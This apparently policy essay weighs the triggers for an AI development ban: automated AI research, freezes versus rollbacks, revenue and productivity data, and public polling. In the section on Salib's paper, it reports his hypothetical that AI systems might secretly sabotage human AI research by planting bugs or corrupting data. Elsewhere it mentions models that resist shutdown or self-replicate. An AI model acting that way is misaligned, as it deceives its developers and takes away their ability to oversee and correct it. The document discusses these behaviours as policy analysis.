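Hernandez thinks that states are unlikely to halt all development at the frontier, and that a ban has to block the most dangerous systems while allowing beneficial progress. A ban triggered by her precursor capabilities would do this better than a general halt if testers could detect those capabilities reliably. Someone who doesn't trust the tests has more reason to prefer the halt, because it doesn't depend on detecting a particular capability in time.

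### Whether AI systems would want to improve themselves

Automated AI research is a popular trigger partly because of an old argument that a capable AI would choose to begin recursive self-improvement, since being more capable would help it achieve any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes this. If he is right, a ban on automated research might guard against something AI systems would choose not to do.

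Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts the usual reasons for humans to fear an AI more capable than they are, and points out that an AI has the same reasons to fear its own successor. The successor might have different goals and be better at pursuing them, and the original would be in its way.

An AI might try to avoid this by giving its successor the same goal that its human designers gave it. Salib thinks this would fail, because AI systems often learn a different goal from the one people reward during training. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. The AI learned to value the keys, so when the researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting every key, although half of them were useless.

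Salib imagines a factory AI that people reward for making paper clips and that learns to care about bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting paper clips in a mould is faster and comes to care about casting. The factory gets more paper clips, but the original AI now has a more capable rival for the same metal. In a shorter version for the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Salib argues that changing its own code would not help the AI either. Once its goals had shifted, the changed system would want to keep the new ones, so the original has a reason not to start modifying itself.

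This holds only if the AI sees the danger before it can improve itself. Salib expects that it would, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, very few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has worked out how to make a more capable AI share its maker's goals. He thinks AI systems would probably gain these abilities in the same order. He predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

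The best reply is that AI systems may not get to decide whether they help build better AI. A company can tell a model to design experiments or write training code for the next model, and the model can do the work without wanting to improve itself. Salib acknowledges that humans could push AI past human level themselves, or run millions of copies of a human-level system whose combined work amounts to superintelligence. He also considers that people might build better AI using narrow tools that have no sense of their own goals. He calls that a serious danger and wants close scrutiny of any attempt to build such tools, which comes close to endorsing the trigger.

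If a model did object, its developer would probably treat the refusal as a fault and train it away, as developers now do with other unwanted behaviour. Salib suggests that AI systems might instead save humanity by working together to sabotage human research, planting bugs or corrupting data. A regulator who discovered this sabotage would struggle to tell it apart from the loss of control that the ban was supposed to prevent.

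The paper is also out of date. Salib wrote the first draft in May 2023, and the 2024 version still describes GPT-4 as apparently not very good at machine-learning research. Current systems already do part of that work because companies assign it to them. Salib also says his argument does not count against careful regulation, and he proposes giving the government the right to pause AI in an article listed on AI Frontiers' *Peter N. Salib* page.

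His argument is more useful as a warning about how to word the law. A law that prohibited AI systems from improving themselves on their own initiative could fail to cover the usual case, in which an engineer starts the process and a manager approves the budget. A trigger based on automated research should depend on how much of the research AI systems do, regardless of who asked them to do it.

### When a line passes without disaster

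If campaigners choose an early line, developers may well cross it before any ban passes. If nothing terrible follows, people could conclude that the warnings were wrong and pay less attention to later ones. A ban that applies only to superintelligence mostly avoids this risk.

This has arguably begun. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI would prohibit training, without causing the catastrophe that Scher and colleagues fear. Labs also trained models more powerful than GPT-4, the limit in the 2023 pause letter, which opponents still mock, according to Mowshowitz.

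Crossing a capability threshold without harm is weaker evidence against the campaigners' warnings than it looks, at least the first time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the campaigners say each new generation of models carries a 5% chance of disaster, and that a legislator thinks it equally likely that they are right and that there is no danger at all. After one generation passes safely, she should still give them about a 49% chance of being right, because they too thought it would probably pass safely. After ten safe generations the figure falls to about 37%, which is a reason to trust them less but hardly a reason to dismiss them.

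If the campaigners had put the risk at 0.1% per generation, her confidence in them would still have been just under 50% after ten generations crossed the line safely. So the loss of credibility depends heavily on how they describe the line. If they had told voters that models above 10²⁴ FLOP were deadly, they would already have lost the argument. Scher and colleagues describe their line as a safety margin, set below the level where they expect danger, so the 50 to 100 models prove very little against it.

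Voters don't usually do this calculation, and a safety margin is harder to explain than a threat. Someone who has heard three warnings and seen no disaster may stop listening, whatever the campaigners actually said. Campaigners could reduce the problem by tying a warning to something people can observe, such as a model that copies itself to another machine during a test. They would have evidence to put before a legislature if the model succeeded, without having made a failed prediction of catastrophe if it didn't.

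Adopting the early limit would also prevent anyone from learning whether crossing it was dangerous, and each year without an incident would give companies another chance to argue that the ban was unnecessary. MIRI's technical body could propose a higher limit as evidence from smaller models came in, which might relieve some of that pressure. It would still have to judge the risk of larger models without having seen one trained under the new rules.

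## What an earlier trigger would restrict, and what that is worth

Some critics reject every earlier trigger because they think it would give up too much useful AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington technology policy think tank, makes this objection to the Sanders and Casar bill (ITIF 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, says better AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and make life cheaper for American families. He thinks politicians who worry about affordability shouldn't ban one of the most promising ways to improve it.

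Castro calls AI's benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks speculative. He favors continuing safety research and testing while developers build more capable systems. He also expects China to keep developing AI regardless, so America would lose its lead and the risks would remain.

The tangible benefits of AI come from models that people already have. Medical breakthroughs would come from better models and, like the risks, are predictions. A ban that left existing models alone would sacrifice only the predicted benefits, though those could be very large.

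### Freezes and rollbacks

A freeze lets people keep today's AI systems but stops them from getting better ones, while a rollback takes away abilities they already use. A hospital under a freeze would keep the software that reads its scans but wouldn't get next year's version. Under a rollback, it would have to switch the software off and find someone else to read the scans. People usually fight harder to keep what they have than to get something new, so a rollback probably loses more support for each dollar of benefit it removes.

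The Sanders and Casar bill is mostly a freeze, but it is partly a rollback, because Sanders and Casar want the new federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Few customers would miss a model's ability to resist shutdown. Hacking is a harder case, because the skill that lets a model break into a system also helps the system's owner find and repair the weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of a security project. If the agency removed the skill itself, and not only its unauthorised use, defenders would lose it too.

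A freeze can also eventually lead to the withdrawal of models already in use. If users found a fault in a model that the bill's pause forbids anyone to modify, its developer might have to either leave the fault in place or withdraw the model.

### Why a ban on automated AI research is now partly a rollback

At the start of 2025, a ban on automated AI research would have taken away little that AI companies already had. Anthropic says Claude then wrote a low-single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026 the share was more than 80%, and one Anthropic employee hadn't personally written any code for about five months.

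These figures are self-reported, and much of the code is unrelated to inventing better AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's service for software developers to a thousandth of its previous rate. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. A ban on automated research would have to exempt this sort of maintenance, or customers would get a less reliable product for no obvious gain in safety.

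Anthropic published a more direct measure in September 2026. It rates the company's AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does all the work without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August, which show how much a ban would take away at each level.

| What the law prohibits | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development affected |
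|---|---|
| AL5: AI works with no human involvement | None of the work measured |
| AL4 and above: AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3 and above: AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 90% |

A ban on AL5 would still be a freeze with no rollback. A ban on AL4 would have affected less than 1% of the work in February, but by August it would have removed the method used for a quarter of it. Drafters who want to avoid a rollback therefore have a reason to act quickly or choose a higher level.

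Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The boundary between close direction and supervision is unclear, so a slightly stricter rater could have produced a figure well below 26%.

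Between August and October, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data and interviewed staff to check how much all this speeds up Anthropic's progress. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. It also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, so the claim that Claude "leads" a quarter of the work is a little overstated.

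METR's estimate depends on Anthropic's index of tests, which covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the removal makes METR's work harder to check but says the details could show other developers how to go faster.

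METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a ban on all AI help in AI research would slow Anthropic. Anthropic now advances at 1.9 times the old pace, and the ban would remove 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. That would leave it advancing at about 1.2 times the old pace, so progress that now takes a year would take about 19 months. It might take longer at first, while engineers got used to writing code again.

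This would be a rollback for Anthropic, but its customers would keep their current models and wait longer for the next one. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, says that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them. So some of the uses the ban ended would involve models the public had never seen.

The ban could also stop some safety research. According to Mint, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development in one week in July, but about 12% of the portion that AI systems drove. A law could exempt safety research if regulators could distinguish it from other AI research, but the two often overlap, because a better way to find a model's mistakes can also help train a model that makes fewer of them.

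The rollback would be far wider if the law banned every agent capable of AI research, whatever its owner used it for, because the same coding agent can repair a shop's website or a script that trains a new model. Fortune (2026) cites a *Science* study finding that AI now writes about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers post on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Microsoft's chief executive gave a similar figure for his company in April 2025. A ban on agents with the ability to do AI research would probably take away those programmers' tools, whereas a ban on using agents for that research would let them keep them.

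### What customers pay for agents

Companies now spend heavily on these tools. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, which summarises the company's filing for its public share sale. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, fourteen times as much as in the first half of 2025. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, up from about 950.

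Most customers pay for what they use, so they can cut back quickly if the results disappoint them. That makes the revenue better evidence of the models' value than a survey. The revenue is also concentrated, with five customers accounting for about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic doesn't seem to be buying this demand with enormous discounts. Nolan's (2026) headline for *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* gives a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts the operating loss at $693 million, or about 4% of revenue.

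The share of the money that comes from coding and agents is harder to estimate. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that coding made up about 44% of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude, and 36% of use on Claude's website. Businesses had automated nearly eight in ten of their interactions. Anthropic's *Economic Research* finds in a later edition that use is still concentrated in coding-related tasks. If the 44% share applied to revenue, coding would have brought in about $7 billion in the first half of 2026. The true figure could be higher, because an agent that works for hours uses far more computing than a short conversation, and customers pay for what they use.

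Investors have also paid for models that don't exist yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about 25 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate. He reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A ban on automated AI research would ruin that plan, but if the ban also applied to those rivals, it would remove much of Anthropic's reason for pursuing the plan.

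### How much more people get done

Agents increase some kinds of output much more than others. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found in other research that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In informal Slack votes in October, some employees put their own speed-up as high as twelve times.

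METR's estimate for the company as a whole was 1.9. These figures use different baselines, so the comparison is loose, but Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, predicts this kind of gap because the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times faster, the job still takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of the original time, so the engineer works only 1.8 times as fast overall. At Anthropic, people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

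The strongest results come from tasks with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model a small AI training program and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up by as much as 52 times.

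Agents also did well on a research project about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

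Claude is less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen the wrong next step, and a Claude model judged that Mythos Preview suggested a better one in 64% of them. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A freeze at this level would leave people with agents that carry out well-defined work very quickly but still need someone to choose the work.

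More activity doesn't always mean more useful software either. Programmers recorded about a billion changes on GitHub in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 they and their agents were recording 275 million a week, which would be a fourteenfold increase if sustained for a year. Some of those changes will be valuable, but the public is unlikely to be getting fourteen times as much good software.

### Why revenue is a poor measure of social benefit

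Revenue measures what customers pay an AI company. It leaves out any benefit to them beyond the price, and gains and losses to everyone else. For example, when an agent finds a security flaw in a bank's software, the bank's customers are safer but pay the agent's developer nothing. Revenue also leaves out the losses of workers who lose their jobs to agents.

Suppose a firm replaces an employee it pays 300 with an AI agent that costs 100 (the numbers are invented). Suppose also that 55 of that 100 goes to computing, roughly the share of revenue that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If the employee finds another job where he produces 300, society gets 300 of extra output for 55 of computing, a net gain of 245. If he finds no other work, society gets the same output as before but has used 55 of computing, although he has more free time. The AI company's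 revenue is 100 in both cases.

A freeze could lower AI companies' revenue even if people used AI as much as before. If nobody could release a better model, companies selling similar ones would have to compete on price, which could help customers.

### An example of what each kind of ban forgoes

Revenue can still give a rough idea of scale. Suppose the AI industry earns 100 this year and would double that every year without a ban. Over the next three years it would earn 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,400. A freeze would hold revenue at 100 a year, and a rollback would also remove half of present revenue, leaving 50 a year.

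| Law (invented numbers) | Revenue over three years | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1,400 | 0 |
| Freeze | 300 | 1,100 |
| Freeze with rollback | 150 | 1,250 |

The freeze accounts for most of the loss, and the rollback adds only 150. On these numbers, a ban that spared every existing product would still lose nearly everything ITIF wants to protect. But customers can already see the 150 and would notice losing it immediately. Much of the 1,100 belongs to products nobody has used and companies that may not exist yet, so fewer people would defend it.

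The result depends heavily on how fast revenue would have grown. At only 10% a year, the industry would earn about 364 over three years without a ban. It would lose 64 of that under the freeze and 214, more than three times as much, under the rollback. Someone who thinks AI progress is about to stall should therefore worry mainly about rollbacks, while someone who expects it to continue should worry mainly about freezes.

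The example probably overstates the cost of a freeze, because more people can start using existing models. Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities stay at their present level, with a company of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. If revenue grew by half each year under a freeze, the industry would earn 712.5 over three years and forgo 687.5 instead of 1,100.

A longer freeze costs much more. Without a ban, the industry in the example would have earned 1,600 in the fourth year alone. Revenue can't keep doubling forever, but an open-ended freeze is still much harder to defend on these grounds than one that ends after a few years.

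### Whether safer tools could provide most of the benefits

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks people would lose much less than ITIF fears. His *Close the Gates* (2024) proposes indefinite limits on how much computation goes into training a neural network and on how fast the network runs. He argues that systems within those limits, which he calls "inside the Gates", could provide nearly all the benefits people really want from AI, though often more slowly.

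Aguirre's first point is that people had done little with the models they already had. GPT-4 was then still among the best, and he expected better algorithms and training data to produce considerably more capable systems from the same amount of computation. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of that size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

Aguirre's other main point is that some of the most useful AI is narrow. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He would let a general model of roughly human ability call on such specialised systems, with the parts communicating in language that people can read. The combined system could be general and better than people, but no single opaque part would be both. Companies would invest in improving and specialising models of the current size instead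 of training bigger ones.

Better algorithms would also weaken Aguirre's limit on computation, which is why the MIRI agreement restricts research into them. But that restriction would prevent some of the progress that Aguirre uses to show how little people would lose under a ban.

His essay is also out of date. In September 2024 he described systems that could match people on well-defined tasks of up to about 30 minutes. By early 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage software tasks that take a person 12 hours. A limit at the level he described would have frozen AI capabilities when he wrote, but now it would severely roll them back.

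Aguirre has since focused more on the kind of system than on its size. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his later book-length essay *Keep The Future Human*, argues for building many forms of AI that remain human tools. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A driverless car has autonomy and intelligence but isn't general, and AlphaFold is neither general nor autonomous. Today's coding agents come much closer to all three, and they are what Anthropic's customers use most. His reply to ITIF is therefore convincing for medicine that depends on tools like AlphaFold, but much weaker for software.

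He also argues for waiting over rushing because, if some benefit does need superhuman AI, people can build that AI later, once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefit. That is true of fusion power but not of a treatment for patients who die in the meantime, and there would be many such patients if a freeze delayed an important treatment by ten years.

### Which scientific benefits need agents

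Aguirre offers a test for when a narrow tool is enough. If people can specify a task precisely, for instance with a formula that scores each answer, developers can probably train a narrow system to do it better than most people. Predicting a protein's shape passes the test because researchers can compare the prediction with a measured structure. Nobody can score a decision about which disease mechanism to investigate next until years later, so that task fails the test.

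Scientists mostly use general AI for work between these two extremes. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* describes Anthropic's study of 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions with Claude's general products, and writing and communication made up 32%. Researchers spend about 28% of their working time on data analysis and 16% on writing and communication. They could keep using today's models for both under a freeze.

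AI helps much less with gathering data, which takes up 28.6% of researchers' time but accounted for 11.5% of the sessions. Often someone has to grow the cells or run the instrument. Developing ideas and hypotheses accounted for 4.2% of sessions. These figures suggest that present-day science would lose less from a ban on highly autonomous agents than ITIF's statement implies, although they measure how often AI is used rather than how valuable its help is, and one good hypothesis could be worth more than thousands of improved charts.

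A ban on automated AI research would target people who work on AI and machine learning, and their field would lose the most. They are 1.2% of the world's researchers but accounted for 15.2% of the research sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A biologist could still use the same agent to clean up her data, as long as the law regulated the use and not the tool.

More capable agents might change this. Anthropic says that if current trends hold, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. A freeze would mean going without such agents, which could perhaps read the literature on a disease, reanalyse old data and plan the next experiment, work that nobody can reduce to a single score in advance.

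Even then, some delays would remain. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. If a new medicine needs two years of research and then eight years of trials, and AI shortens the research to two months, patients get it after a little more than eight years instead of ten. That is a benefit, but much smaller than the twelvefold speedup in the research.

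### Workers and avoided catastrophe

Some of the losses to customers would be gains for workers. Aguirre expects AI at the level of human experts to disrupt employment faster than society can adjust. Anthropic's company of 100 people doing the work of 1,000 would benefit its owners, but it would hurt the other 900 people unless it sold ten times as much or they found work elsewhere. A freeze would protect people from agents that don't exist yet and give those whose work is already changing more time to retrain. Only a rollback would give workers back the tasks that agents have already taken over, and customers would have to pay more for those tasks.

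Avoiding a catastrophe could be worth far more than what an earlier trigger would restrict. If 100 in the earlier example stands for $100 billion, a three-year freeze forgoes $1.1 trillion of revenue. If the freeze lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, it would be worth the lost revenue as long as the catastrophe would do more than $110 trillion of damage. The world produces roughly that much in a year, and human extinction would be a far greater loss than one year's output.

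The same comparison can be made in lives. Suppose a freeze causes a three-year delay in treatments that would save a million people a year. Three million people would die as a result. With about eight billion people alive, the freeze would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points.

Castro could accept this arithmetic and still oppose the freeze. If China carries on, as he expects, an American freeze might not lower the risk, and three million people would have died for nothing. The calculation also becomes less persuasive as the probabilities shrink, because anyone can justify almost any sacrifice by claiming it reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million.

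An earlier trigger also has to justify its cost by how much more it reduces risk than a ban on superintelligence alone, which would leave nearly all of this AI on the market. If Scher and colleagues are right that the superintelligence ban would come too late, that extra reduction is most of the earlier trigger's total and could easily be worth $1.1 trillion. If regulators could reliably stop developers just short of superintelligence, the earlier trigger would give up the same AI for very little extra reduction in risk.

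## How public support changes as the trigger moves earlier

An earlier trigger would forbid more of the AI that people might want, so it should have fewer supporters. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey in which the same 2,000 American adults answered questions about two triggers. According to the polling firm Bryson Gillette's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 56% thought that nobody should develop expert-level AI, or not until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. For "superhuman AI", which means much the same as superintelligence, the share was 64%.

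The firm interviewed people online between 29 September and 5 October, reaching them by text message or through a panel. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents first read a description of each kind of AI. For expert-level AI, the examples included running a research project from start to finish and treating patients as well as a specialist. Superhuman AI meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and can design even better AI. Both descriptions mentioned supporters and critics, but critics warned of "significant" risks from expert-level AI and "extreme" risks from superhuman AI. Respondents also read that many researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks, which is a reason to prefer the earlier trigger. Few respondents expected the change to be quick.

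The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) splits the total for expert-level AI into two parts. They add up to 57%, which differs from the total, probably because of rounding.

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
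| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

Moving the trigger from superhuman AI to expert-level AI loses a net eight points of support. Most of that support moves to the ambiguous group, whom a campaign might find easier to win back than committed opponents. The share of people who wanted companies to go ahead was almost the same for both kinds of AI. Among people who opposed superhuman AI, 18%, or about 12% of all adults, were ambiguous or content about expert-level AI. The net loss is smaller than that because some other people were stricter about expert-level AI than about superhuman AI.

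Moving the trigger earlier would reduce support far more for a permanent ban than for one that could end. Nearly twice as many people would permanently rule out superhuman AI as expert-level AI.

People seem to be more accepting of expert-level AI than of superhuman AI mainly because they expect more good from it, and much less because they think it is safer. Among respondents, 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 75% said the same of bringing education and healthcare to everyone. No benefit of superhuman AI scored above 67%, the figure for solving all major scientific challenges, and ending disease, ageing and death scored only 58%. On average, the listed benefits scored about 68% for expert-level AI and 60% for superhuman AI, while the listed risks scored 62% and 65% as reasons not to build it. These averages are rough because the lists differ.

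Bryson Gillette also tested how much people knew about what AI can already do. The gap between the two triggers was four points among low scorers and six among moderate scorers. For high scorers, the published figures are 71% and 72%, but the 71% must be a mistake because it makes that group's three answers add up to 109%. A figure of 61% would correct the total and also fit the overall 57%. If 61% is right, the gap among high scorers is eleven points, and where the trigger is matters more to them than to the other groups. High scorers are also more cautious than low scorers about both kinds of AI.

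The institute campaigns against superintelligence and published these results three days before it released its 2025 statement. The questions look reasonably balanced, but its summary is less so. The institute writes that only 5% support the status quo of fast, unregulated development, but this counts only people who want development as quickly as possible. Adding those content with normal business processes, who arguably come closer to supporting the status quo, brings the total to 16% or 17%. The institute says it knows of no earlier large public survey on the subject and encourages independent researchers to run more.

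### What an eight-point gap means for adoption

Suppose a ban's chance of adoption were proportional to its public support. A ban on superhuman AI would then be 64/56, or about 1.14, times as likely to pass as a ban on expert-level AI. The earlier ban would give more protection if it was more than 1.14 times as likely to work. If the later ban had a 50% chance of working, the earlier one would need a little over 57%. The earlier trigger would then be the better choice for anyone who thinks a ban on superintelligence alone would probably come too late.

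The effect of the eight-point gap in support depends on the threshold for adoption. In a referendum decided by a simple majority, both bans would pass despite the gap. If a law needed 60% support, only the ban on superhuman AI would pass, however effective the earlier ban might be. Legislatures fall somewhere between these cases, and legislators listen to donors and party leaders as well as to polls.

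The figures also measure opinion before anyone has campaigned against a ban. If advertising by AI companies cut support for each ban by ten points, support would fall to 54% for the later ban and 46% for the ban on expert-level AI. Only the later ban would keep its majority, although the ratio between the two figures would rise only to 1.17. The companies would probably fight harder against a ban on expert-level AI, because it would stop products they hope to sell soon. If they cut support for that ban by fifteen points, it would fall to 41%.

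Another result from the same survey makes the 1.14 look even less reliable. An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe had 64% support, the same as the ban on superhuman AI. A pause would stop companies before they reached expert-level AI, so if support simply fell as the trigger moved earlier, the pause should have had less support than either ban.

Respondents could support more than one approach, however. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, so at least 37% of adults supported both that and an immediate pause. Because the two policies conflict, many respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution instead of choosing a policy.

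### A poll in which the earlier trigger did better

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The institute asked about principles like those in the declaration that Bannon, Beck and several unions backed the following month. In the poll, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support, while 76% agreed that nobody should design AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

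The earlier trigger here was two precursor capabilities, self-replication and autonomous self-improvement, and it had seven points more support than the ban on superintelligence. Support was also firmer, with 62% strongly agreeing, compared with 45% for the superintelligence ban.

The weapons may account for much of this. Someone with no opinion about self-improvement could agree because she didn't want a computer in charge of nuclear missiles. Respondents had also just read several pairs of statements for and against human control of AI, and large majorities had chosen control each time. After that, few people were likely to disagree with a list of dangerous abilities, especially one presented without an opposing argument.

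People may also find it easier to reject a specific behaviour than a level of intelligence. Nearly a quarter weren't sure about superintelligence, compared with 18% for the list. Most people can picture a machine that refuses to switch off, but "superintelligence" is abstract, and even experts define it differently. If that explains part of the difference, voters might be more willing to support a ban on the precursor capabilities that Hernandez suggests than a ban on superintelligence.

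That advantage might disappear if voters were told what the law would forbid in practice. A voter who hears "autonomously self-improve" probably imagines a runaway machine, and may not realize that a loosely worded ban could also stop an engineer at Anthropic from asking Claude to speed up a training program.

### When voters can choose regulation instead

Support for a ban can change by far more than eight points depending on what alternative the pollster offers. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation, asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones, which would last until research had proved that such systems would be safe. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording and a margin of error of 4.2 points.

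Voters preferred the ban to no regulation of AI companies by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. So at least 42% of voters preferred the ban to no regulation but didn't choose it over standards.

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) concludes that the 63% were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry. Similarly, 57% supported a ban on local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative came with guardrails and protection for jobs.

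However, the standards in the question would require companies to build in guardrails that succeed in stopping their models from evading human control. A voter who believed the guardrails would work had little reason to want a ban as well, because she would get the safety without giving up the AI. Supporters of a ban doubt that anyone knows how to build such guardrails for a superintelligence. A fairer question would describe standards that require companies to try to build them.

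But opponents of a ban can make the same promise in Congress without having to show that they can keep it. Once legislators are debating a ban, 21% may therefore be a better guide than 63% to how many people would insist on halting at today's models.

The same voters also considered a statement closer to an endpoint trigger, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That is 61 points above the 21%, but 42 of those points come from changing the alternative that voters were offered to the same ban. The other 19 points, between 82% and 63%, reflect the form of the question as well as the trigger, since people could agree with the statement without rejecting anything else. The difference between 82% and 21% therefore does not show that an earlier trigger loses three quarters of its supporters.

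The pollsters didn't ask voters to choose between safety standards and a ban that covers only superintelligence. Such a ban might also lose heavily, in which case campaigners would gain much less from keeping the trigger late than the 82% suggests.

The party breakdown is a bigger problem for supporters of an earlier trigger. Nearly equal shares of Democrats (84%) and Republicans (83%) agreed that companies should wait before building AI smarter than humans. But 73% of Democrats and only 56% of Republicans preferred the ban on anything beyond today's systems to no regulation. Support was 11 points lower among Democrats and 27 lower among Republicans. Part of this difference is probably because "no regulation" appeals more to Republicans, and each party's figures are based on only about 350 people. Even so, a campaign that moved its trigger to today's models might keep most of its supporters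 on the left but lose many on the right, whose support makes the coalition unusual.

### Polls from autumn 2026

After Sanders and Casar announced their bill in September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill's pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence together. According to Common Dreams, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans were in favour. That month, Politico published a poll of Americans on a pause alone, which Common Dreams also covered. The table shows both polls alongside the June results. All four proposals would stop development at roughly today's level.

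| Poll | What people chose between | For the halt | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban on systems beyond today's, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Politico, September | Pause on more advanced models, or continued development | 48% | 31% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban on systems beyond today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Data for Progress, September | Support or oppose a pause and a permanent superintelligence ban | 68% | 25% |

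Support varies by 47 percentage points across polls, even though the trigger hardly changes. People can cite polls to argue either that the public demands a halt or that it rejects one.

Data for Progress probably got the highest figure partly because it asked about the pause and the ban on superintelligence together. Some of the 68% who supported this package may have wanted only one of the two and accepted the other. Politico asked only about the pause. More of its respondents were also undecided, about 21% compared with 7%. Among those with an opinion, 61% supported the pause and 73% supported the package, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 12.

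How the proposal relates the pause to regulation may matter even more. Common Dreams describes the pause in the bill as lasting until guardrails are in place. A voter who heard it that way could support the pause as a means of getting regulation. In the June question, people had to choose between the two, and most chose regulation. Campaigners for a halt would do better to present it as the first step towards safety rules than as a replacement for them.

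The 68% also supported a permanent ban on superintelligence, although only 30% of adults had said "never" to superhuman AI a year earlier. Alarming news may have changed some minds since then. But respondents in 2025 could choose to wait for proof of safety, and many people who would accept a permanent ban would probably prefer to wait.

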